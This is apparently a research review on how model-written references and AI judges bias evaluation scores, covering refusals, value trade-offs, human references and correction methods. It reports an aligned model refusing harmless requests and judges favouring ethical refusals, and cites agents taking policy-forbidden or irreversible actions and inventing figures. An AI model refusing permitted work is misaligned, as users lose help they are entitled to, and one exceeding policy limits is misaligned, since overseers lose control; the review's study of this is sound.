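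They also tested model judges, including the smaller version of Prometheus 2. When that judge chose the translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Pombal and colleagues found that direct interference was stronger than indirect, so the bias in the IBM study may be milder than in this example. But the IBM study also measured similarity to the same text the student had learned to imitate, which the data-selection experiment did not.

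### When a validated judge goes out of date

Evaluators usually justify a judge by showing that it ranks existing systems much as people do. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this validation no longer holds once developers build the judge into new systems, for example by using it to re-sort search results or filter training data. The new systems do get better, according to people as well as the judge. But the judge is now scoring systems that already reflect its own preferences, which none of the systems in the original validation did. Its ranking can then favour the systems that use the judge most over the ones that serve people best.

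The re-sorting experiment by Dietz and colleagues in the first section shows each of these steps with one judge, Umbrela. It is an extreme case because the systems used the same judge that scored them. There is some evidence that a looser connection is enough to inflate scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that model judges were significantly biased towards search systems that rank results with a language model. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes an entry in a 2024 search competition that scored consistently higher under automatic judgements than under human ones.

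Dietz lists four conditions for trusting a judge:

- The judge is independent of the systems it scores.
- It answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall verdict.
- It works from human-made material that a model couldn't guess.
- People recheck it against current systems in every round of evaluation.

Evaluators can arrange the last three themselves, but independence also depends on what developers do. Using several judges or varying the prompts gives only temporary protection, because developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz adds that a judge can't distinguish between systems on qualities it doesn't recognise. Even a fully independent judge will therefore struggle to separate the best systems.

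According to Dietz, human judgement is different because developers can't build it into a system in the same way. Alignment training comes closer to this than search does, since developers train reward models on human ratings and then optimise against those reward models. But a reward model only reproduces past ratings, and people can still reject a new answer that it scores highly. Dietz therefore asks for new human judgements instead of more old ones.

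The same reasoning applies to metrics. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with users' choices on answers from models that nobody had trained to raise BLEU. The agreement they found is weak evidence about answers from models that have been trained that way, and they rightly used a judge and human comparisons to evaluate their own BLEU-trained models. The validation of Prometheus 2 has a similar gap. On the one benchmark where Kim and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings, the larger version reached a correlation of 0.56, against 0.68 for GPT-4. The answers in that benchmark came from Alpaca, Vicuna, Bard and GPT-3.5, none of which was trained on Mixtral's text, so the correlation doesn't show how well the judge grades the models in the IBM study.

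## Values carried by model-written references

A student model trained on a teacher's answers learns the teacher's phrasing, but also when to refuse, what to warn about and which of two good aims to favor when they conflict. If the teacher also writes the references, a score against them partly measures whether a candidate makes the same choices as the teacher.

Padhi and colleagues give three examples, which they describe as cherry-picked, comparing the original Mistral-7B with the version they aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When a user asks for pranks to play on someone in the bathroom, the original lists eight, such as leaving a plastic spider near the toilet, and adds a reminder to consider the person's feelings. The aligned model declines, citing privacy. When a user asks for an impression of Donald Trump, the original writes one, while the aligned model replies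 that it can't do impressions. When a user asks for insults for someone from Russia, the original lists stereotypes with a warning that they are hurtful, while the aligned model refuses on grounds of equality.

### Swapping the reference

If each answer to the Trump request is scored against the other, using BLEU limited to single words and word pairs, the refusal scores 0.06 and the impression scores 0.09. A copy of the reference would score 1. Most of the words the two answers share are words like "to" and "and". The two prank answers share a longer phrase, "someone while they are in the bathroom", but both took it from the user's question.

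A judge with an answer key would probably also reverse its verdict if the key changed from a refusal to a list of pranks. It would first mark the list as a mistake, then mark the refusal as a failure to answer the question.

These scores show only that the answers differ. Which answer is better aligned depends on whether an assistant should help with a mild prank, and whoever chose the reference has already decided that question. The Declaration only partly settles it. Its ban on discrimination supports declining to insult Russians. It protects privacy but does not mention pranks, and its protection of freedom of expression, if anything, favours the Trump impression.

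### Telling style from values

Style covers length, format and tone. Values cover whether the answer helps the user, what it warns about and which aim it puts first. A feature is style if an editor could change it and still leave the user with the same help, advice and warnings. For example, turning the eight pranks into a paragraph changes the style, while removing them changes the values. Values are therefore part of the content bias that remains after paraphrasing.

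The line between style and values isn't always clear. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, treats the tone of a refusal as a matter of principle. Under the 2025 version that Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested in *SpecEval*, refusals should be about a sentence long and never "preachy". In one of their examples, all the judges rated GPT-4.1's short refusal compliant and the answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash non-compliant. Yet *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that include an explanation and offer alternatives. Whether a long refusal counts as a fault could therefore depend on the standard used.

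Judges can easily tell whether a model refused, but deciding whether the refusal was the right response is hard. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges from different companies checked translations and summaries of legal material for refusals and added disclaimers. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers.

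### Refusals in the eyes of judges and users

Model judges and people differ on that question. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena that users had also judged. A trained classifier sorted the answers by type, including ethical refusals, which cite harm, legality or morality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

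The table gives the win rates and Pasch's estimates of how much a refusal changes the chance of winning compared with an ordinary answer. The estimates adjust for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt, and whether the other answer was also a refusal or carried a disclaimer.

| Who judged | Ethical refusals, win rate | Adjusted effect | Technical refusals, win rate | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
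| Users | 8% | −32 points | 16% | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | −12 points | 27% | −20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | −23 points | 24% | −29 points |

The win rates exaggerate the gap because users called far more ties than the judges did, so the adjusted effects are a better guide. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals as much as users did but was 20 points more lenient towards ethical ones. Llama was harsher than users on technical refusals and more lenient on ethical ones. The stated reason for a refusal seems to matter, since a general preference for refusals can't explain this pattern. Pasch suggests that alignment training taught the judges to favour ethical reasons for refusing, though the study didn't test the cause.

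The classification depends on the reason the model gives, which may not be the real one. The aligned model's answer about Trump would count as a technical refusal, although the original model could do the impression and the two models differ only in the training on values.

Pasch deliberately doesn't say whether the users or the judges are right. The users vote on responses to their own prompts, and someone who asks for help with a scam is a poor judge of whether the model should have refused. But many of the refused requests in such data are probably harmless, and in those cases the user's annoyance is good evidence that the model was wrong to refuse.

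Ethical refusals made up only 2.6% of the answers, so a 20-point gap would move an average score on ordinary prompts by about half a point. On a safety test where a quarter of a candidate's answers are ethical refusals, the same gap would move the score by 5 points. The judges are also old, and newer ones may or may not still favour these refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classified 3,200 replies with GPT-5.5, found that most models still justify their refusals on ethical grounds, so model-written references are likely to contain the kind of refusal the older judges favoured.

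### Style against safety and correctness

A judge that responds mainly to style could miss a difference in values. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges on Arena-Hard for an overall preference and a separate preference on each of five criteria. Across the candidates, the overall score correlated with the style score at 0.999, averaged over four judges, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

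They also altered every answer by the best-scoring candidate and measured how much its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The second experiment is more convincing because it changes the answers themselves. In the first, the same judge gave all the scores, so a high style score may reflect other qualities of the answer. Safety scores also hardly varied between most candidates, which left little variation to correlate with other scores. The changes in the second experiment aren't equally large, though, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the false fact may appear in only one.

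These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect sizes are out of date. The confound still matters for interpreting a score, because when a candidate shares both the reference writer's tone and its values, a high score from a judge could be due to either or both.

### How far models differ on trade-offs

If all well-aligned models made the same choices, it would matter little which one wrote the references. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

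Claude 4 Opus then described a range of possible answers to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each model's answer to a point on that scale. The disagreement on a request x is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

D(x) = max( SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2 )

The researchers counted disagreement as high when D reached 1.5. If six models scored 5 on one value and six scored 2, D would be 1.5. Of about 300,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000, and at least two disagreed significantly on more than 220,000.

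The researchers built the requests to provoke disagreement, so these shares are weak evidence about everyday use, but the direction of the differences is more useful. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. When a grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models, unlike most of the others, declined to write as him and offered sympathy instead. A candidate that wrote the letter would lose points if the reference came from one of those three models and gain points if it came from most of the others.

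*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) found systematic differences in what AI systems classify as hate speech. A summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, gives the example of a sentence that calls a group "great people" but refers to it with a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool classed such sentences as harmful, while other systems seemed to judge them by their positive sentiment.

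These differences in behaviour don't show that the developers' written specifications differ as much. Zhang and colleagues checked answers only against OpenAI's Model Spec, which they considered the only detailed one available in 2025. Ahmed and colleagues did score models against other developers' documents. Overall, Anthropic's models followed the OpenAI specification more closely than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic's did badly on the rule about short refusals. The two companies' standards evidently overlap a good deal, and a reference written by a developer's own model isn't always the best guide to that developer's specification.

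### The case for closeness as the intended measure

The best defence of model-written references is that they do carry values and should. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model follows a particular standard needs references that apply it. If the reference writer follows a published specification that the evaluators accept, then a model's agreement with the reference writer's choices is part of its quality rather than a bias in the score.

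It is reasonable for a reference to carry a value when the document settles the question. IBM's conduct code forbids employees to trade on inside information, so if a user asks whether an employee may buy shares in a company that IBM is about to acquire, a reference that says no carries a value that IBM's evaluators would want it to carry. A candidate answer that says yes should lose points, even if it is well written.

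Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take this view of alignment in *Specalign*. They treat the developer's specification as the target, draw sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's specification, and train models on answers that obey or break them. With GPT-4o-mini as the default judge, average compliance with the rules rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for a Llama model and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. This measure raises a difficulty for the defence. If evaluators accept a specification, they can score answers against it directly, and a reference is useful only as an example of how to apply it.

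The defence also holds only if the reference writer follows its specification. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often a developer's model satisfies that developer's specification according to the developer's own judge. They call this three-way consistency. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each statement in the specifications. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

OpenAI's model failed on about a quarter of the prompts when OpenAI's own judge scored it against OpenAI's own standard. The researchers chose prompts to produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, so this figure isn't the failure rate in everyday use. The gaps between companies are hard to interpret because each has a different document, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow. Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar scores, so there was little sign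 that a developer's judge was especially lenient towards its own model.

Some answers failed even though they were better than what the specification called for. In an emergency, it required models to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Judges therefore marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. A reference writer that followed this rule perfectly would write a worse reference.

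OpenAI now publishes its own test of this kind, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. In a sample run in the documentation for *model spec evals*, GPT-4o-mini had a compliance rate of 62% over 587 prompts, apparently judged by GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones probably do better. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) split Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents into about 200 testable rules each and put models under pressure over several turns. Violations fell from one generation of Claude and GPT models to the next, but some persisted, including invented figures and irreversible actions by agents.

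Other evidence suggests that compliance depends heavily on the model. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports that, when tested as agents, Claude Opus 4.8 took actions forbidden by its developer's usage policy in 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 took actions forbidden by its own developer's policy in 79%. A usage policy is narrower than a specification, and every scenario involved something prohibited. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a model follows a document because its developer published it.

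An evaluator must also accept the document as a standard. LawAI notes in a commentary that these documents are written mostly by company employees. A developer testing its own model already has a reason to use its own text, but an evaluator comparing models from several companies would need a reason to hold them all to one company's text.

### When the specification allows several answers

A specification leaves some questions open even when everyone accepts it and the reference writer follows it. Zhang and colleagues' compliance checks give an idea of how often this happens. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole Model Spec and judged answers from five OpenAI models, and the majority verdict counted. The table is based on 1,000 requests of each kind.

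| Requests | All five models comply | All five fail or are ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Random value trade-offs | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The 17.9% is the most relevant figure. On those requests, at least two of the five models were three or more points apart on the scale from 0 to 6, yet the judges found that every answer complied with the specification. Scoring against a reference written by any one of the models would have favoured the answers closest to that model's own.

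In one such case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to make tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues consider these fuller answers arguably better, and such answers would score higher against a reference that included safety advice. This extra standard may improve on the specification, but it comes from the reference writer, and evaluators who accepted the specification haven't necessarily accepted the writer's additions.

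This can change a ranking even when the candidates follow the specification equally well. Suppose, with invented rates, that a specification allows two answers on 20% of the prompts, and a judge gives credit only for the one in the reference. A candidate trained on the reference writer's text chooses that answer on 90% of those prompts, and an unrelated candidate on 50%. If they do equally well on everything else, the related candidate scores 8 percentage points higher (0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5)).

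Scoring directly against the specification avoids that bias but depends on how the judge reads the specification. Zhang and colleagues' three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42 on compliance, compared with 0.98 for spotting refusals in the legal study. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that this violated the specification's requirement for factual accuracy, while o3 judged it acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false. References can settle such disputes by showing which reading to use, but only if someone with authority over the specification has approved them. Without that approval, the reference writer's reading is used by default.

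Sometimes no answer can comply with every rule in a specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a model look for conflicting pairs of equal rank. The model reported 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments to be added to code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code back. Under one rule, the model should leave everything else unchanged, and under another, the code should run. A reference answer has to break one of these rules, so scoring against it penalises answers that break the other instead.

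Outright contradictions seem rare, with five confirmed among 405 rules, though the search may have missed some. Xie and colleagues warn that disagreement between models doesn't prove a specification is faulty, because it may come from differences in training. This warning applies less to the 17.9%, where the judges compared each answer with the text and passed it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only the reference writer and measured the effect on value-related scores. Lee and colleagues come closest with their swapped references, but they changed a factual answer rather than the writer, and they didn't test refusals, warnings or trade-offs.

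Chang et al. and Shi et al. compared reference writers, but only by overall agreement with human preferences. The writers they compared also differed in style and ability, so even a separate score for values would have mixed the effects of style and ability with those of values.

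## Choosing who writes the references

An evaluator can have people write the references, have people check a model's drafts, combine references from several models, or use no references at all.

| Who writes the references | What this removes | What it leaves | Cost of each reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Kinship between the writer and a candidate | Human mistakes, the writer's own choices, hidden use of models | About an hour for an expert answer |
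| One model, with people checking | Most mistakes | The model's style and choice of content | Probably less time than writing |
| Several models | Much of each model's own bias | Whatever the models share | Well under a cent per model |
| Nobody | The reference writer's influence | The judge's own preferences | None |

### People

Translation evaluators have usually assumed that a human reference is better than the output they score against it. WMT's data make it possible to test this, because expert annotators mark errors in the human reference as well as in each system's output, usually deducting 5 points for a serious error and 1 for a minor one. *REBEAL* collects the results for 2022 to 2024. The reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and for none of the three in 2024.

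| 2024 language pair | Rank of the reference | Error points per segment, reference | Error points per segment, best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| English–German, reference B | 6th of 19 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| English–German, reference A | 9th of 19 | 2.23 | 1.69 |
| English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Only English–German appears in all three years, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The gaps are also small. Reference B scores 0.27 points below the best German system, about a quarter of a minor error per segment. Still, human references are no longer reliably better than the best systems, so scoring against them can also penalise a better translation.

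Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair and year. The range partly reflects how strict the annotators were. The two highest shares come from campaigns in which annotators also found the most errors in the systems' output, and in one of these the reference still ranked first. Many of the errors concern style, and annotators almost never rated those as serious.

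To see how faulty references affect metrics, the researchers took German, Chinese and Korean references for 705 English segments and corrupted them in seven ways. For example, they added typos, appended an unrelated sentence, reversed a negation or replaced names with other names. Each metric M then scored the same translation h against the clean reference r and the corrupted one r′. The violation rate is the share of segments where the corrupted reference gives the higher score:

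violation rate = share of segments with M(h, r′) > M(h, r)

Three of the eight metrics don't use the reference, so their scores can't change. The table gives the results for the other five. Its last column shows how many of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems changed order when the references had swapped names.

| Metric | Highest violation rate, other six corruptions | Violation rate, swapped names | System pairs reversed by swapped names |
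|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 6% | 98% | 6 to 8 |
| BERTScore | 5% | 95% | 5 to 7 |
| UniTE | 6% | 65% | 4 to 5 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 12% | 27% | 2 to 3 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 14% | 23% | 1 to 3 |

Of the other six corruptions, a reference in a different language was the worst for XCOMET and MetricX. The researchers count this as a failure, but the reference still has the right meaning, so there is some reason for a metric that compares meanings to tolerate it.

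The result for swapped names is suspicious. Swapping names raised chrF by an average of 43 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but a wrong name in the reference should slightly reduce its overlap with a correct translation. A published example suggests what went wrong. For the English sentence "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours", the clean German reference is a close translation with no name in it. The "swapped" reference is a different German sentence, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden". Software probably mistook "Voll" for a surname and replaced it in "Voll aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden" ("Fully charged, it lasts about 4 hours").

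If the swapped references generally came from another set of translations that happened to be closer to the translations under test, that alone would raise chrF. This explanation fits the results, since chrF rose by 49 points on segments with few swapped names but by only 33 on segments with many, as if the different wording raised the score and each wrong name then lowered it. The violation rates and reversed pairs therefore probably don't measure the effect of a wrong name.

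A weaker version of the claim is probably still true. One wrong name changes only a few characters in a long segment, so it barely affects the score from a metric based on overlap.

The researchers also looked at real mistakes by human translators. English–German has two human references for 2024, so they treated reference B as a translation and scored it against reference A. They kept the 288 segments where B had no marked errors. B's average chrF score was 59.9 where A had no marked errors either and 52.2 where it did. But the CometKiwi score, which doesn't use the reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments with a flawed reference were probably harder in other ways.

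They also report that chrF's correlation with human scores fell from 0.14 to −0.16 when reference A was flawed. This is hard to interpret, because a translation without marked errors should get the same human score on every segment, and correlation is undefined when one set of scores is constant.

For alignment, the closest equivalent to a human reference translation is an answer written by a person. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 438 instructions with human-written responses, covering 11 kinds of task. For each instruction, they paired an answer from each of four models with one from Llama 3.1 405B, giving 1,752 pairs. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written response. The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 70B judge agreed with the majority of three raters, and how often the remaining rater did.

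| Task | Judge, no reference | Judge, human reference | Remaining rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Creative and other free writing | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| All 11 tasks | 66.2% | 67.9% | 67.0% |

The human response helped most on tasks where the text supplied the answer. It seemed to hurt on the tasks closest to advice, which were brainstorming (for example, what to look for when buying a car) and open questions. But with only about 160 pairs per task, a drop of three points could be chance, and GPT-4's agreement on open questions rose from 49.1% to 53.3% with the human response. Averaged over all tasks, GPT-4 gained 3.2 points, while the smallest Llama judge lost 1.9.

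Human responses also worked better than model-written ones as references for judges, but model-written references worked better for a metric that compares vectors. This may be because all the candidates were models. A human reference differs in style from every candidate's response, which makes it harder for a similarity score to pick up differences in content.

When Lyu and colleagues had judges compare the human responses directly with model responses, every judge strongly preferred the models' text. The human responses may be worse, or the judges may be showing the shared preference for model-written text described earlier. Either way, an evaluator who uses a model to screen human references for quality will tend to discard the ones least like a model's answer.

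### Whether the person wrote it

A paid writer can also ask a model for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for free-text answers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This doesn't measure how much of the text came from models. They also cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of workers rely on models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

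Researchers mostly relied on weak signs to identify AI-written answers, such as a style that sounded like AI or an unusually fast answer. Only five of the 44 researchers used automatic detectors, which are unreliable on edited text. Among those who took precautions, 68% warned workers against using models and 32% disabled copying and pasting, but a worker can ignore a warning or retype an answer. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

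People paid to write references may use models to write them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) paid people to answer three open-ended prompts for comparison with models, but dropped the submissions because they suspected that models had written most of them.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) suggests how hidden model text could affect a benchmark. The researchers took Flores, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in many languages, and replaced the non-English versions with a language model's translations. Most translation systems then scored higher, and their ranking could reverse. The researchers replaced every reference, so a benchmark with a few model-written ones should change less.

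Using a model to write references secretly is worse than doing so openly, because the evaluator doesn't know which candidates are related to that model. References that people wrote before chatbots were common avoid this problem, but candidates may have been trained on them. The safest new references come from writers the evaluator knows and can watch at work, which adds to the cost.

### A model's draft that a person checks

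Expert checking removes mistakes from model-written references well. In the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, judges did almost as well with GPT-4o answers that experts had checked as with answers written by people. The expert edits that Shi and colleagues used to help GPT-4o judge adversarial pairs also helped judges from other model families. On the full set of 319 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 82.8% to 84.6% and Qwen 2.5 72B from 79.9% to 81.8%, a gain of about six pairs each.

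The expert saw GPT-4o's draft but not the competing answers, and probably corrected the draft's errors while keeping its approach, as the post-editors of machine translations did.

A calculation with invented rates shows how much bias this can leave. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts contain a mistake, and take the two candidates from the earlier example of faulty references. On those questions, the related one repeats the mistake 80% of the time and is right 10% of the time, against 10% and 50% for the unrelated one. The mistakes then give the related candidate an undeserved lead of 11 points:

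0.1 × [(0.8 − 0.1) − (0.1 − 0.5)] = 0.11

Suppose the reference also picks one of two acceptable answers on another 20% of questions. At the rates in the earlier example about specifications, this adds 8 points to the lead, for a total of 19. If people then check every draft and fix 80% of the mistakes, the lead from mistakes falls to about 2 points, but the other 8 points remain because the checkers have no reason to change an acceptable answer.

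Paraphrasing the checked draft would reduce the bias towards the model's wording but wouldn't affect those 8 points. Asking the checker to list what a good answer should contain before reading the draft might affect them. For the question about falsified safety records, a checker who had already written "regulator" and "protection from retaliation" would notice that the draft mentions neither. This takes longer, which reduces the saving over writing from scratch.

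Checkers can also use models. A checker who asks a model whether a draft is correct may leave the evaluator only a ticked box, whereas a worker who pastes in a model's answer leaves text to examine.

### References from several models

Shi and colleagues also collected references from five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. A judge compared each pair of answers five times, with a different reference each time, and they used the majority verdict.

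| Number of references | Average accuracy of 11 judges |
|---|---|
| 1 (the best single writer) | 81.4% |
| 2 | 81.8% |
| 3 | 82.2% |
| 5 | 82.3% |

So four extra references, and five times as many judgements, added less than a point. In a separate comparison on four of the five datasets, accuracy was 78.2% with GPT-4o's reference alone and 78.9% with voting. Putting three references into one prompt gave 76.2% or 74.8%, depending on the instructions. These prompts were also worded differently, so the number of references may not be the reason for the drop.

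These figures measure accuracy, and voting could reduce bias towards one model's relatives without changing accuracy much. To see how, split the bias of candidate c under writer w into a part that c gets with any model's references and a part specific to w. Averaging c's scores over K writers gives:

average bias(c) = shared(c) + (1/K) Σ specific(c, w), summed over the K writers

Suppose a candidate gains 10 points when a related model writes the references and nothing otherwise. If scores are averaged over five writers and one of them is related to the candidate, the gain falls to 2 points. A Claude model scored with the pool above would gain 4 points, because two of the five writers are Claude models, so an evaluator should count model families instead of models. Without averaging, the gain may shrink less. Multi-reference BLEU, for example, counts a match with any reference, so a candidate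 can keep most of its advantage even if only one reference comes from a related model.

Adding more models doesn't shrink the shared part, so pooling helps less when the models are more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They converted the answers into vectors and found that the average similarity between two different models' answers to the same prompt was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, two of the five reference writers above, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not give real diversity.

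For comparison, answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original study's data, they found that answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Answers from the least similar models in the original study therefore score about the same as answers with different ideas, and those from the most similar models score about 0.1 higher.

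Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in the original study. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence about whether different models agree.

Counting ideas is more informative than comparing vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. About 80% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and people might choose a river just as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time.

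When models share a favourite answer, voting can make it more dominant. Suppose each model independently picks the river metaphor 80% of the time, and a judge prefers whichever answer matches the reference. With one reference, an equally good thief metaphor loses to the river 80% of the time. With five references and a majority vote, it loses 94% of the time. Similarly, if most models recommend reporting falsified safety records to a manager, adding more models makes an answer that recommends going to the regulator even less likely to win.

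Pooling helps more where models disagree, as they often do when two values conflict in a request, such as one to write a letter in the voice of a user's late father. A pool of references would then contain both choices, and neither would count as the only right answer. If the references split evenly, though, the result of a majority vote depends on which model the evaluator adds last.

### A separate reference for each answer

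A reference can also start from the answer under test. In *RevisEval* (2024), a model revises each candidate's answer y to the prompt x, following a criterion a, and the revision becomes the reference for that answer:

r* = revise(y, given x and a)

score = judge(y, given x, a and r*)

A metric such as BLEU can replace the judge. The score then reflects how much the reviser thought needed changing. This handles cases with two acceptable answers, because a candidate that recommends the regulator is compared with an improved version of its own advice rather than with advice about a manager. The revision also keeps the candidate's wording wherever the reviser sees nothing to fix.

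The bias now depends on the reviser. A model will probably change little in text that resembles its own, so candidates related to the reviser will stay close to their references and score well. In the translation experiments, systems scored much higher against corrections of their own drafts, even though people made the corrections. A reviser may also accept a mistake because it has just read the answer containing it, as reference writers did in the tool-call experiments. Each answer needs its own revision, so the evaluator can't check the references once and reuse them for every candidate.

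### No reference

Judging without references may reduce accuracy only slightly, but the bigger drawback is bias. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the Llama judge without a reference agreed with people 66.2% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Deutsch and colleagues argue that a reference-free metric is one text generator grading another, and they draw three consequences from this. First, a developer can generate many answers and submit the one that the metric scores highest, since scoring them doesn't require a hidden reference. Second, the metric favours models similar to the one it is built on. Third, it can penalise text that is better than anything its own model would write, including text written by people.

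All three follow because the metric gives its highest score to the answer its underlying model ranks first. Once a candidate is better than that model, more improvement can take it further from that answer and lower its score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend using these metrics to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress on a task.

Gain and colleagues take nearly the opposite view for translation. A good translation preserves the meaning of the source text, so they want scoring against the source to be the main method, with references as supporting evidence. They acknowledge that metrics without references often correlate less well with human ratings. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo compared translation systems slightly less accurately when it saw both the source and the reference (87.6%) than when it saw only the reference (89.1%).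 They think this shows that the model was bad at comparing texts across languages, and that dropping the source would only hide the weakness.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A scorer that really checks a translation against the source has less room for its own preferences, because the source determines most of what a correct translation contains. However, a metric may give the source little weight, and that weight can depend on the language. In the replacement test by Gain and colleagues, a wrong reference worsened MetricX's score more than a wrong source did in 96% of translations into English, but in only 47% of translations out of English. A scorer can pass this test in one language and fail it in another, so an evaluator has to repeat it for each use.

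They also suggest having a judge assess the translation against the source before it sees any reference. The same order could work for advice when there is a document to check it against, such as IBM's conduct code or a medical guideline. The judge would first decide whether the answer follows the document, then look at a reference for points it had missed. For a question that no document settles, like the one about the safety records, the judge would have to rely on its own opinion in the first step.

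## Measuring and correcting the bias

An evaluator can measure how much the choice of reference writer affects a ranking by scoring the same answers again with another writer's references.

### Every candidate under every writer

Suppose models A and B are both candidates, and each also writes references for the same prompts. The scores in this table are invented.

| | A's references | B's references |
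|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 72 | 66 |
| Candidate B | 64 | 68 |

Each model wins under its own references. To separate quality from own-reference advantage, write each score as:

score(c, w) = quality(c) + leniency(w) + d × [c = w]

Leniency(w) is how much writer w's references raise or lower everyone's score. The own-reference advantage d applies only when the candidate wrote the references. Subtracting B's score from A's removes the leniency:

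Under A's references: lead + d = 72 − 64 = 8

Under B's references: lead − d = 66 − 68 = −2

Adding the two lines gives a real lead of 3 points for A, and subtracting them gives an advantage of 5 points for whichever model wrote the references. The evaluator would have reported A ahead by 8 using only A's references, and B ahead by 2 using only B's.

This calculation assumes that there are enough prompts to keep noise small, that neither writer's references favour a candidate for any other reason, and that both models have the same own-reference advantage. If the advantages differ, the four scores determine only their sum, which is 10. The real lead is then 3 + (d_B − d_A)/2. For example, if A's advantage were 8 and B's were 2, the two models would be equally good.

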